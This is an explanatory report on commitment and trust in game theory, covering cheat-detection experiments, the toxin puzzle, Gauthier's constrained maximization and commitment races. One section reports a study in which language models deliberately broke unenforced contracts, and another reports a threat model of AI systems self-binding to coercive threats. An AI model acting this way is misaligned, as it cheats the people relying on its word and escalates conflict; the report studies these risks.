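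Suppose the payoffs are 6, 4, 2 and 0, an agreement costs 1 to arrange, and two players who both offer one split the cost. In a population of such players, each earns 3.5. A cheat who enters it earns 6 minus the compensation, so the compensation must exceed 2.5 to keep her out. In general, it must exceed T − R plus half the cost of arranging the agreement. If cheats are already as common as honest proposers, the compensation must exceed 2.75, because a proposer who meets a cheat bears the whole cost of the agreement.

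This is only slightly more than the fine of 2 that deters a cheat in the sequential game. But the calculation assumes that someone always succeeds in collecting the compensation from a person who has just broken her word.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models unenforced agreements between players who can walk away. Each player first decides whether to accept a joint commitment, and if both accept, each pays a fee. Each player then cooperates, defects or leaves, and this choice can depend on whether the commitment was formed, which gives 18 strategies. One strategy is to accept every commitment and always defect. A player gets 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. If either player leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1. In a population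 of 100, players tend to imitate those who earn more.

The freedom to leave made players slightly more willing to accept commitments, but it did not make them cooperate. Even a small fee almost eliminated cooperation, and players left more often when they got more for leaving.

Song and Han then added an institution that rewards players who cooperate after committing themselves. When players received 0.1 for leaving, a reward above about 0.75 changed a population of defectors into one that mostly cooperated. As the reward increased, players who accepted commitments only to break them became rare, and players who cooperated only under a commitment replaced them. A reward of 0.75 is less than the 1 that a player gains by defecting on a cooperator in this game, so players still have a motive to cheat.

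A more lenient rule, which rewarded committed players for anything except defection, attracted a different kind of opportunist, who accepted the commitment, left at once and collected the reward. The lenient rule produced less cooperation, but it sometimes made the population better off overall because leaving had a benefit of its own.

Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, ask whether an institution should reward those who keep agreements or punish those who break them. In their model, two firms do better if they adopt different technologies, and the firm that gets the more profitable one agrees to compensate the other. Some firms accept the agreement and then ignore it. For the same budget, rewards produced more coordination than punishments, especially when the budget was small. In one of the two games studied, coordination fell steadily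 as the institution spent more of its reward budget on getting firms to sign, probably because payments for signing also go to firms that will break the agreement. The firms face a coordination problem, however, so the advantage of rewards may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Experiments with conversation before the game

Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. In their experiment, 99 students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The students could make promises, but nothing enforced them. Each then predicted what the other two would do. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, half the payoffs used here.

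Players cooperated in about 74% of their decisions. Of the people they expected to cooperate, 81% did so, and of those they expected to defect, 57% defected. With random guessing, only about 26% of the second group would have defected, so the predictions clearly contained some information. But players were right about 76% of the time overall, compared with 74% for someone who always predicted cooperation. Their main mistake was trusting too much. They expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators, but also from 60% of the defectors.

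Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments in Canada for *We can see inside* and combined the results with those of the original and two earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig in 2002 and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt in 2012. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that she predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

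| Experiment | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brosig** | 143 | 10 minutes in pairs | 2.58 |
| **Sparks and colleagues, first** | 60 | 25 minutes in groups of three or four | 0.90 |
| **Sparks and colleagues, second** | 84 | 30 minutes in groups of three | 2.19 |
| **Sparks and colleagues, third** | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes in pairs or groups of three | 4.00 |
| **All six experiments combined** | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 |

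The combined ratio is significantly better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. But the results vary a good deal, and the first of the three new experiments found no ability. Sparks and colleagues suggest that that experiment's larger groups may have given players less opportunity to judge each other. They also find that players generally predicted too much cooperation, as the students did in 1993.

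The ratios leave out players who announced that they would defect. Including these players would have made the predictions look more accurate, because their partners always believed them, but it would not have shown that anyone can detect a cheat who hides her intention to exploit her partner.

Some players in the new experiments may have already known each other, but this does not seem to explain the results. In the first experiment, where the researchers recorded who knew whom, players did no better with people they knew. In Brosig's data, every prediction about an acquaintance was correct, but there were few such predictions, and excluding them reduces her ratio only to 2.34.

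### Small talk, gestures and faces

Manson and colleagues had 105 students in Los Angeles talk for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three strangers, and told them about the game only afterwards. Each student could keep $3 or give it to another, who would receive double. The payoffs were therefore 9, 6, 3 and 0, again in the same proportions as in this report.

The students cooperated 66% of the time. They correctly guessed how another student had treated them in 109 of 206 cases, when chance would have produced about 108. In 87% of cases, a student expected the other to do what she had just done. This may partly explain why the students did barely better than chance, because each guessed after making her own choice and may have wanted to justify it.

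Manson and colleagues also found that students expected slightly more cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring callousness and manipulation, after controlling for the students' own choices. They take this as support for the view that such people are good at charming others. If that view is right, this is an example of the mimicry that is a problem for the theory of emotional signals.

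People who watched a video of the conversations did little better. Viewers who did not know about the game until afterwards were right 228 times out of 409, compared with about 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who knew about it in advance were right 213 times out of 411, compared with about 207 expected by chance.

Other researchers have looked for the signs that give cheats away. David DeSteno and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were less generous in a game if, while talking to a stranger beforehand, they had more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces. People also expected less from a robot that made these gestures. Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures in their recordings and found that the gestures predicted neither what people did nor what others expected of them.

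The evidence on faces is similarly mixed. In the 2012 experiment by Reed and colleagues, players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than those who showed contempt. Several studies have found that observers can predict cooperation from photographs or short videos of strangers. But Sparks and colleagues note that predictions tend to be less accurate when people have not met face to face or when the game comes as a surprise.

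### Promises for high stakes

Students playing for a few dollars have little reason to lie skilfully, but television game shows offer larger sums. In 2012 Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed subjects a programme in which two contestants play a prisoner's dilemma, and asked how likely each contestant was to cooperate. On average, the subjects rated contestants who cooperated as only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than contestants who defected. The subjects correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who volunteered a promise.

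In 2019, Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder studied the promises contestants made on the British programme *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants who said explicitly and unconditionally that they would split were more likely to do so than those who hinted at it or attached a condition. The researchers argue that people who mean to steal dislike outright lying, so they prefer words that they can later claim were true.

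This sign is easier to use than a crossed arm, because a listener can ask for a plain promise and notice whether she gets one. But it works only if thieves would rather not lie. A thief who does not mind lying can make the plain promise too, and she gains more from it when listeners have learned to rely on such promises.

### Comparing the experiments with the models

The players in 1993 were more accurate than the combined odds ratio of 2.19 suggests, but still well short of meeting Gauthier's condition. They expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors, a ratio of about 1.5. With payoffs in these proportions, the condition requires a ratio above 2 even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer. If 74% of people were constrained maximizers who judged others this accurately, their average payoff would be about 3.0, while cheats would average about 3.8.

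They could improve the ratio by trusting fewer people, but not by enough. At an odds ratio of 2.19, they would be twice as likely to trust a constrained maximizer as a cheat only if they trusted fewer than one constrained maximizer in six. They would then miss most of their opportunities to cooperate.

By the same figures, a cooperator in Frank's model who accepted only partners she expected to cooperate would meet a cooperator 81% of the time instead of 74%. This would raise her average payoff by about 0.3, so half an hour of conversation would not be worth a cost of 1. The 74% is close to the model's prediction of 75% only by coincidence, because nobody derived the cost of 1 from the behaviour of real people.

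Frank's cooperators must also be able to use what they learn to avoid cheats. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an experiment that let players refuse partners. They more often refused people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect, which is the opposite of what the model requires.

The comparison is not exact, because the experiments recorded people's actions and the models concern their dispositions. A constrained maximizer defects if she distrusts her partner, so a player who judged her character correctly would still have predicted her choice wrongly. But over 90% of the students in Los Angeles treated both partners alike, so their choices probably did not depend much on whom they were facing.

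Weak detection may still be useful when combined with a weak penalty. A fine of 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator is too small to deter a cheat by itself, but it makes undetected cheating less profitable. With that fine, and if cheats were detected as accurately as the players managed in 1993, constrained maximizers would earn more than cheats once they made up about 90% of the population. Without the fine, they would earn less than cheats no matter how numerous they were.

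## Whether to keep a commitment that nothing enforces

Suppose the first player in the sequential prisoner's dilemma could read the second player's intentions without error. He would cooperate if he saw that she intended to cooperate in return. But once he has cooperated, she does better by defecting. If no contract, deposit or feeling of guilt will change her payoffs, she has to form an intention that she knows from the start she will do better to break. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can form such an intention, and about whether she should act on it once the first player has cooperated.

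### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) reduced the problem to a single person's choice. A billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that the man trusts completely will detect whether he has the intention. He doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and the money would be in his account hours before he was due to drink it.

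The man would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so fear of the toxin does not stop him. He first plans to intend to drink it, collect the money and then change his mind. But someone who plans to change his mind does not intend to drink. He then decides that he really will drink it. By tomorrow afternoon, however, the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking will only make him ill. He can see tonight that he will reason this way tomorrow, so he expects not to drink, and again he lacks the intention.

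A precommitment device would solve his problem, but the billionaire's contract forbids it. He can't sign an agreement to give everything he owns to the political party he likes least if he doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't. The contract also rules out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. As midnight approaches, he can only grit his teeth and mutter that he will drink the toxin.

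Kavka concludes that people only partly control their intentions. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so those reasons limit what someone can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. The man has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. People usually judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act makes sense, and here the two standards conflict.

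The second player in the prisoner's dilemma faces the same conflict if the first can read her mind. But her cooperation gives the first player 4 instead of 0, whereas nobody benefits if the man drinks the toxin. Someone could therefore think she owes the first player her cooperation and still agree with Kavka about the toxin. Gauthier makes no use of this difference, because he wants to justify keeping commitments without appealing to morality.

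### Gauthier's argument from dispositions to acts

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. If people can read each other well enough for constrained maximizers to earn more than straightforward ones, it is rational to be a constrained maximizer. On this view, a constrained maximizer then acts rationally when she cooperates with another constrained maximizer, even though she could get 6 by defecting.

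In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends the link between disposition and act with a version of Hume's story. The farmer whose corn ripens first will sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect and no future harvests to share. He is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so she will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return. He cannot do this if he judges each act solely by its consequences from then on, because he knows he will have nothing to gain from helping once his own corn is in. He therefore harvests alone, although he would have been better off exchanging help.

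Gauthier denies that this is the best a rational person in the farmer's position can do, because being rational does not limit what someone can do the way a lack of strength or skill would. If a person's reasons lead him to a worse life than he could have chosen, Gauthier thinks that person has misunderstood what his reasons are. The farmer also can't give most weight to his assurance while he is asking for help and to his own convenience afterwards. If he can foresee that he will put convenience first, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour now.

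Gauthier therefore judges whole ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if he uses them, counting the opportunities they open as well as the acts they lead to. If the farmer deliberates in a way that allows him to give sincere assurances, he gets his neighbour's help. Because of this benefit, it is rational for him to deliberate that way and to help her when her turn comes.

By the same reasoning, Gauthier would drink the toxin. He imagines that the billionaire would accept a device after all, so the man could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in his mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth both that night and the day of illness. Gauthier argues that it would then be rational for the man to spare himself the night and simply decide to drink. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the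 toxin."

This shows that deciding would be the easier method if it worked. The man on the couch has no choice left in the morning, but the man who has only decided must still pick up the vial himself, and the dispute is about whether he should.

### Making oneself irrational for good reasons

Kavka, Parfit and David Lewis agree with Gauthier that such dispositions and intentions can be worth having, but they deny that this makes the resulting acts rational.

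Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, considers a threat of retaliation that will deter an enemy only if it is sincere. Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he can consistently call the first right and the second wrong. He grants Gauthier that to give yourself an intention, you may have to give yourself a desire to carry it out, and that carrying it out will then satisfy that desire. But if the new desire clashes with everything else you want, Lewis thinks satisfying it is rational only in a minimal sense.

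Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, returns to the father who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. While drugged, the father beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier had answered that these acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the father take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts now only do harm, but they still come from a disposition that benefits the father, so Gauthier has to call them rational. Parfit finds this hard to believe. He thinks the father had good reason to make himself irrational for a while, but that what he does in that state is still irrational.

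Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to the original form of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier began with the standard theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He then argued that people would be better off if they believed his theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true. But the two theories are incompatible. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs would be rational by its standard.

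Gauthier later dropped that starting point, and in *Assure and Threaten* he rejects the comparison between acts and beliefs. A useful belief can still be false, because its truth does not depend on how anyone reasons. Gauthier sees no equally independent standard for acts, so he thinks we can only ask which way of deliberating serves a person best. His critics think we can judge an act by whether it itself serves the agent's ends. The toxin puzzle cannot settle this disagreement, because the critics object that drinking the toxin makes a person ill for nothing, while Gauthier objects that a person who deliberates as the critics recommend fails to collect a million dollars.

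### Threats that have already failed

Deterrence is a harder test for Gauthier, because carrying out a useful intention can be disastrous. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation can reliably protect it from a rival. The nation is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, so forming the intention seems rational. If the rival attacks anyway, retaliation would kill a great many people and protect nobody. But if a rational intention makes the intended act rational, the nation should retaliate.

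Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agrees with Gauthier that someone who has justified a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. Kavka and Lewis treat the two justifications as independent questions. Lewis also thinks the puzzle has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised. It arises only if retaliation would serve no purpose of its own and the enemy would be deterred only by a sincere intention to retaliate, not by a bluff, an automatic response or uncertainty about what might happen.

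In Parfit's example, two castaways can read each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which he can reasonably expect to be best for him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first castaway threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original principle, it is rational for the second to refuse, although he knows they will both die. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.

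### Gauthier's revised test

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind and held that a person should keep a commitment only if she expects to end up better off by keeping it than if she had never made one. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player gets 4 if she keeps her assurance and would have got 2 if she had never given it. She should therefore keep it, although she could get 6 by breaking it.

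A person can have reason to keep an assurance even if it was not the best one she could have given. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that is worth that much to him, and later realises that the seller would have taken $50. Gauthier thinks he should still pay $100. If he felt free to back out of any offer he came to regard as too generous, sellers would have no reason to trust his offers. But suppose someone promises to meet a friend and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break the promise if doing so will only slightly inconvenience his friend.

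Threats normally fail the test. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops contributing, but the other stops anyway. The first farmer would rather maintain the lane alone than do without it, and he could have done that without ever making the threat, so it would be irrational for him to carry it out. A person has to carry out a threat only when it has failed, and by then he knows that making it was a mistake, whereas he has to act on an assurance when it has worked.

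This test also prevents some useful agreements, as Gauthier shows with another pair of farmers. If they exchange help, the first has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0, for an average of 6.4. If he receives no help, he gets 5. But if he exchanges help and is unlucky, he will wish that he had given no assurance, and the test allows him to break it. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. Since he would return her help only 80% of the time, helping him would bring her 8 on average, so she refuses.

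Gauthier tries to recover such agreements by looking at policies instead of single commitments. If a policy of giving risky assurances has made someone better off overall, they should keep even an assurance that has turned out badly. A firm might have reason to carry out a failed threat against a competitor who cuts prices, if its policy of making such threats has been profitable. But nobody can rationally adopt a policy that includes what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because the harm they would suffer by carrying it out would outweigh any benefit from the whole policy. He accepts that a rational person will sometimes be unable to make a threat that would have saved her.

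Parfit's example can also be adapted to the revised view. Suppose the castaway's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Even if the bomb kills him now, he will have lived longer than he would have without that disposition. If past benefits can outweigh present costs, he should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed. Gauthier's test for policies seems to give the same result.

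Gauthier could reply that an act is rational only if the disposition behind it still serves the agent when she acts. The castaway could then give up the coconut. But the second player in the prisoner's dilemma would lose her reason to cooperate, because once the first player has cooperated, her disposition can only lower her payoff by 2. MacIntosh makes the same point about timing in *Preference's Progress* (1991). If the second player is free to revise her disposition, she will switch to defecting as soon as the first player has moved, and he will foresee this. If she cannot revise it, it forces her to cooperate, which explains her act but does not make it rational.

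Gauthier can avoid the castaway's problem by applying his test only to single commitments, where earlier benefits do not enter the comparison. The test then supports cooperating in a one-shot dilemma and not carrying out a threat that has failed. But it still counts a benefit that the second player will keep whatever she does, and Gauthier's critics do not accept that this benefit gives her a reason to cooperate.

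### Resolute choice, regret and Binmore's objection

McClennen also thinks that a rational person can keep a commitment that nothing enforces. A resolute person chooses the best plan she can and then carries it out, without judging each step separately. In McClennen's game, Column plays No-U because this was part of the plan that led Row to play No-D. She doesn't have to pay for a precommitment device. As with Gauthier's argument, this works only if Row can tell what Column has planned.

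McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, thinks it misleading to call such a person constrained, since she never acts against her preferences at the time of choice. Column would prefer 4 to 3 if she looked only at the payoffs, but she prefers to play No-U when Row has relied on her to do so. Most writers have tended to treat preferences that shift with context in this way as irrational, but McClennen argues that they can be rational because they are useful.

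MacIntosh likewise proposes that people change what they want. The second player has an ordinary self-interested reason to start preferring cooperation with people who have suitable preferences. Once she does, she cooperates because she wants to, and she needs no special theory of rationality to justify it. Both proposals remove the conflict between her plan and her preferences. But Kavka's man could not acquire an intention just because it would be useful, and it is not obvious that she can acquire a preference that way.

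Michael Bratman, who disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, holds that it is rational for a person to keep an intention if, once the plan is complete, she would be glad she had kept it and would have regretted giving it up. Strotz's consumer passes this test if he will be glad in old age that he saved. The man with the toxin fails it, because he will be a millionaire either way and will regret making himself ill.

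The second player's commitment to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also seems to fail Bratman's test if she cares only about her own payoff. She will look back on her payoff of 4 and know that she could have had 6 by defecting. The test is therefore a better argument for resisting temptation than for cooperating with strangers.

Gauthier and McClennen both assume that people can choose a disposition, hold themselves to it by willpower and display it reliably to others. Binmore doubts this. If people could do it, he argues, a game theorist would treat the choice of disposition as an extra move before the game, like signing a contract, and defection would still be rational in the prisoner's dilemma itself. His objection shifts the question to whether resolute people exist and whether others can identify them, but it doesn't show that a resolute person would be making a mistake.

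### Testing language models against a resolute standard

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) apply resolute choice to AI agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They argue that an agent can have reason to keep a contract even in a single encounter with no enforcement. They assume that each party would rather have a contract that both keep than no contract, would rather not sign if it expects the other to exploit it, and can see what the other plans to do. An agent that plans to cheat will then find no partner, so its best plan is to comply. The sequential prisoner's dilemma fits these conditions, since a contract that both keep gives each party 4, no contract gives each 2, and being exploited gives 0.

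A plan to comply unconditionally would invite the other party to cheat. Sajja and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the contract until the other party breaks it, and refusing to cooperate after that. They used a program that follows this rule both as an opponent for the language models and as a standard of comparison.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated catering business. A customer pays for regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, and a supplier buys the ingredients and makes the food. Payments and deliveries alternate over 11 weeks, and in some versions ingredient prices vary and stock spoils or fails to arrive. The researchers told each model to maximise its own payoff. They gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to separate keeping contracts from negotiating them. The table shows how the models did as suppliers when the customer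 followed the recommended rule.

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| **Program following the recommended rule** | 2.8% | 49.0 |

The models also broke contracts as customers. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. It averaged 366, compared with 344 for the program. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms could be met 95% of the time as when they could be met 55% of the time. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done partly by a language model, classified about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'.

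The models cheated much less when the researchers told them not to be the first to break a contract or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. With these prompts, they broke between 2.8% and 13.1% of contracts. Their payoffs also fell, so that they earned about as much as the program when acting as customers and much less than it when acting as suppliers.

Sajja and colleagues conclude that the models put narrow self-interest ahead of the kind of commitment that makes trade possible. The results show that these models often break unenforced contracts when told to maximise their payoffs, but are weaker evidence that the models fall short of resolute choice. The argument for complying assumes that the other party can see an agent's plan and refuse to sign. In this part of the experiment the contracts were already in place, so a model could not lose its partner by planning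 to cheat.

Resolute choice may not even forbid the breach that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured. Suppose that both parties get 4 if they keep the contract and 2 if they don't sign, and that withholding the last payment moves 1 from the supplier to the customer. A supplier who foresaw this would still sign, because 3 is better than 2, so the customer's best plan is to withhold the payment and get 5. The supplier cannot deter this by retaliating, because it has already delivered everything. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover such small, late breaches and suggest that preventing them may require repeated dealings or some other outside incentive.

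## Binding threats and races to commit first

People who can bind themselves to keep promises can usually also bind themselves to carry out threats. Suppose a man demands 3 from a shopkeeper and threatens to break her window if she refuses. A broken window would cost her 5, and the risk of arrest is as bad for him as losing 1. If he is free to decide after she refuses, he will walk away, so she refuses. But if he has given a hired thug orders that nobody can cancel, she does better to pay 3 than to lose 5. Giving an agent fixed instructions can also secure cooperation, but here it secures the man a payment for which he gives nothing in return.

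The shopkeeper could have protected herself by making a binding commitment never to pay. If the man had known about it, he would have had no reason to hire the thug. The outcome therefore depends on who commits first.

### Chicken

Game theorists study this problem through the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives a simple version:

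| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Row dares** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Neither player has a dominant move, because each does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game has one equilibrium in which only Row dares and one in which only Column does. In a third, each dares half the time, so they crash one time in four and each gets an average payoff of 3.

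If Row throws his steering wheel out of the window while Column is watching, she knows he cannot swerve. She gets 2 by swerving and 0 by daring, so she swerves and he gets 6. But if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash and each gets 0.

Suppose both players can commit before the game, but neither learns whether the other has committed until it is too late to commit too. A player who commits gets 6 if the other has not committed and 0 if the other has. A player who waits gets 2 if the other has committed and otherwise averages 3 from the ordinary game. Committing is better if the chance that the other has committed is below 60%, so in one equilibrium each player commits 60% of the time. They then crash in 40% of games and average 2.4 each, less than the 3 they would average if neither could commit.

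### Why each side commits too early

Row can avoid a double commitment by acting sooner. If Column plans to commit at noon, Row gains by committing at eleven and letting her see it. Column can foresee this, so she has reason to commit at ten.

However, they know less if they commit early. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Column's steering has jammed and she cannot swerve, and Row can find out by waiting. If he were the only one who could commit, he would wait, then dare if her steering worked and swerve if it didn't, for an average payoff of 5. Committing immediately would bring him an average of 4.5, so the information is worth 0.5. But if Column would use the delay to commit first, waiting would bring him only 2. He therefore commits without finding out whether she can swerve, and they crash one time in four.

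In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can happen to any consequentialists, by which he means agents who choose acts entirely by their expected consequences. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear for their reputation. Each therefore gains by committing before the others do, even though all of them would benefit from learning more before they commit.

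An agent commits first if it makes its commitment before learning about its rival's, even if it does so later in time. Once it works out what its rival has committed to, its best response may be to submit, so it has a reason to commit before thinking about its rival at all.

Kokotajlo is mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by changing their own code. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that AI systems may find it easier to make drastic commitments and to make them credible, and that some may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that people also make threats and get into costly fights, especially where no government restrains them. But he describes his claims as weakly held and is not certain that the problem is big.

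### Incompatible demands in bargaining

Schelling had warned of a similar problem in ordinary bargaining in 1956, when he noted that a negotiator may commit himself to a position the other side cannot accept. Suppose Schelling's house buyer has made his $5,000 bet against paying more than $16,000 for the $20,000 house. The seller would sell for as little as $14,000. Before hearing of the buyer's bet, however, he makes his own $5,000 bet that he will not accept less than $18,000. At $18,000, the house would cost the buyer $23,000, including the lost bet. At $16,000, the seller would keep only $11,000 after paying his. At any price, at least one of them would do better to walk away, so they lose a sale that could have benefited both.

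They might still pay the holders of the bets to cancel them, but each would prefer the other to cancel first.

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalized Schelling's idea. Two bargainers try to commit themselves to demands before they know how costly it will be to back down. Each later learns his own cost but not the other's. A bargainer may therefore demand too much, hoping the other will back down, and if neither does, they reach no agreement. Crawford showed that even rational bargainers can fail to agree in this way.

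Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a stronger conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) by adding a small cost of trying to commit. Suppose two people are dividing 10. Each attempt to commit costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability *q*. If only one person is committed, the other takes whatever is left. If neither is committed, they get 5 each. If both are committed to incompatible demands, they get nothing.

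The players can't both be expected to commit to demanding 5, because one who expects the other to demand 5 can get 5 without committing and save the 0.1. If she does not commit, the other should demand everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly eliminated dominated strategies. When *q* is less than 1 and the cost is low enough, the only outcome left is that both players try to commit to taking everything, and they end in conflict with probability *q*².

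If *q* is 0.9, for example, both get nothing 81% of the time, and each averages 0.85 after paying for the attempt. Either would do worse by waiting, because someone who waits gets 5 if the other's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5.

If commitments never fail, a player who is sure that the other will demand everything gets nothing whether or not she commits, so she may as well avoid the cost of committing. Two of the surviving outcomes therefore give everything to one player. In a third, both players usually commit. With the numbers above, each waits only 2% of the time, so they end in conflict about 96% of the time.

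The model's pessimistic result depends partly on its assumptions that the bargainers commit simultaneously and cannot renegotiate if their commitments conflict. Still, it shows that bargainers can end up with nothing even when they think clearly and know what is at stake.

### Proposed remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to wait until the facts are clearer. This works if the other side waits too, or if it cannot gain much by committing first. One proposal is to enforce a delay by entering each commitment on a public register and making it binding only after a fixed period. If two commitments conflicted, the player who registered second could make her commitment depend on whether the first player withdrew his. But everyone would have to use the register, because a player who could bind himself elsewhere could restart the race.

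A player can also refuse to look at the other's commitments. If Row learns that Column is wearing a blindfold while he still has his steering wheel, he gains nothing by throwing the wheel out, because she cannot respond. Putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to ignore what the other player does, so the players may race to put theirs on.

Others reply that a sensible person would not reward a commitment made to exploit her. Suppose one player demands a share of $10, and the second can accept or leave both with nothing. The second player thinks $5 each is fair. If the first demands $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he averages slightly less than $5. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, and his average is again slightly less than $5. He therefore gains nothing by demanding more than $5, even if he commits first.

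When he demands $6, this policy earns her about $3.33 on average, instead of the $4 she would get by always accepting. It prevents the demand only if he expects her to follow it and cares about his average payoff. If he bound himself earlier because he thought she would give in, they sometimes lose the whole $10. He may also sincerely think that $6 is fair, or have bound himself to punish anyone who holds out for $5. Firmness alone cannot then deter him, since he is trying to change her behaviour in the same way.

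Kokotajlo considers a similar reply, that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. He answers that the pressure to commit early may lead them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. He once resolved to follow a decision theory that works like making many commitments at once, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

The parties could instead agree in advance on how to divide any gains. They can do this before they know what they will be dividing, by committing to a procedure and applying it when they meet. But they must choose the same procedure, or at least compatible ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullying. One defines bullying by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so they go to war when they meet years later.

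The two solutions can differ a lot. Suppose an agreement can give Row 5 and Column 10, and each further unit for Row takes 2 from Column, until he has 10 and she has nothing. Without an agreement, both get 0. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, so each gets about 6.67. If Row insists on his Kalai-Smorodinsky share and Column on her Nash share, each regards the other as the bully.

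### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy that doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have played. The parties bind themselves to replace a destructive conflict with a less harmful one, but continue to bargain as if the conflict were as harmful as before.

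Suppose two sisters inherit a field, and each hires an agent who can either press her claim or yield. The payoffs are the same as in Chicken. If both agents press, a lawsuit uses up everything the field is worth, and each sister gets 0. The sisters sign a binding agreement to use arbitration instead, which leaves each of them with 1. But they still pay their agents as if the lawsuit had taken place, so an agent earns nothing when both press.

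The agents have the same incentives as before, so they should press as often as before. If both would have pressed one time in four, each sister's average rises from 3 to 3.25. If they would have pressed more often, the sisters gain more, and if they would never both have pressed, nobody loses. The sisters don't have to agree on which of these is true.

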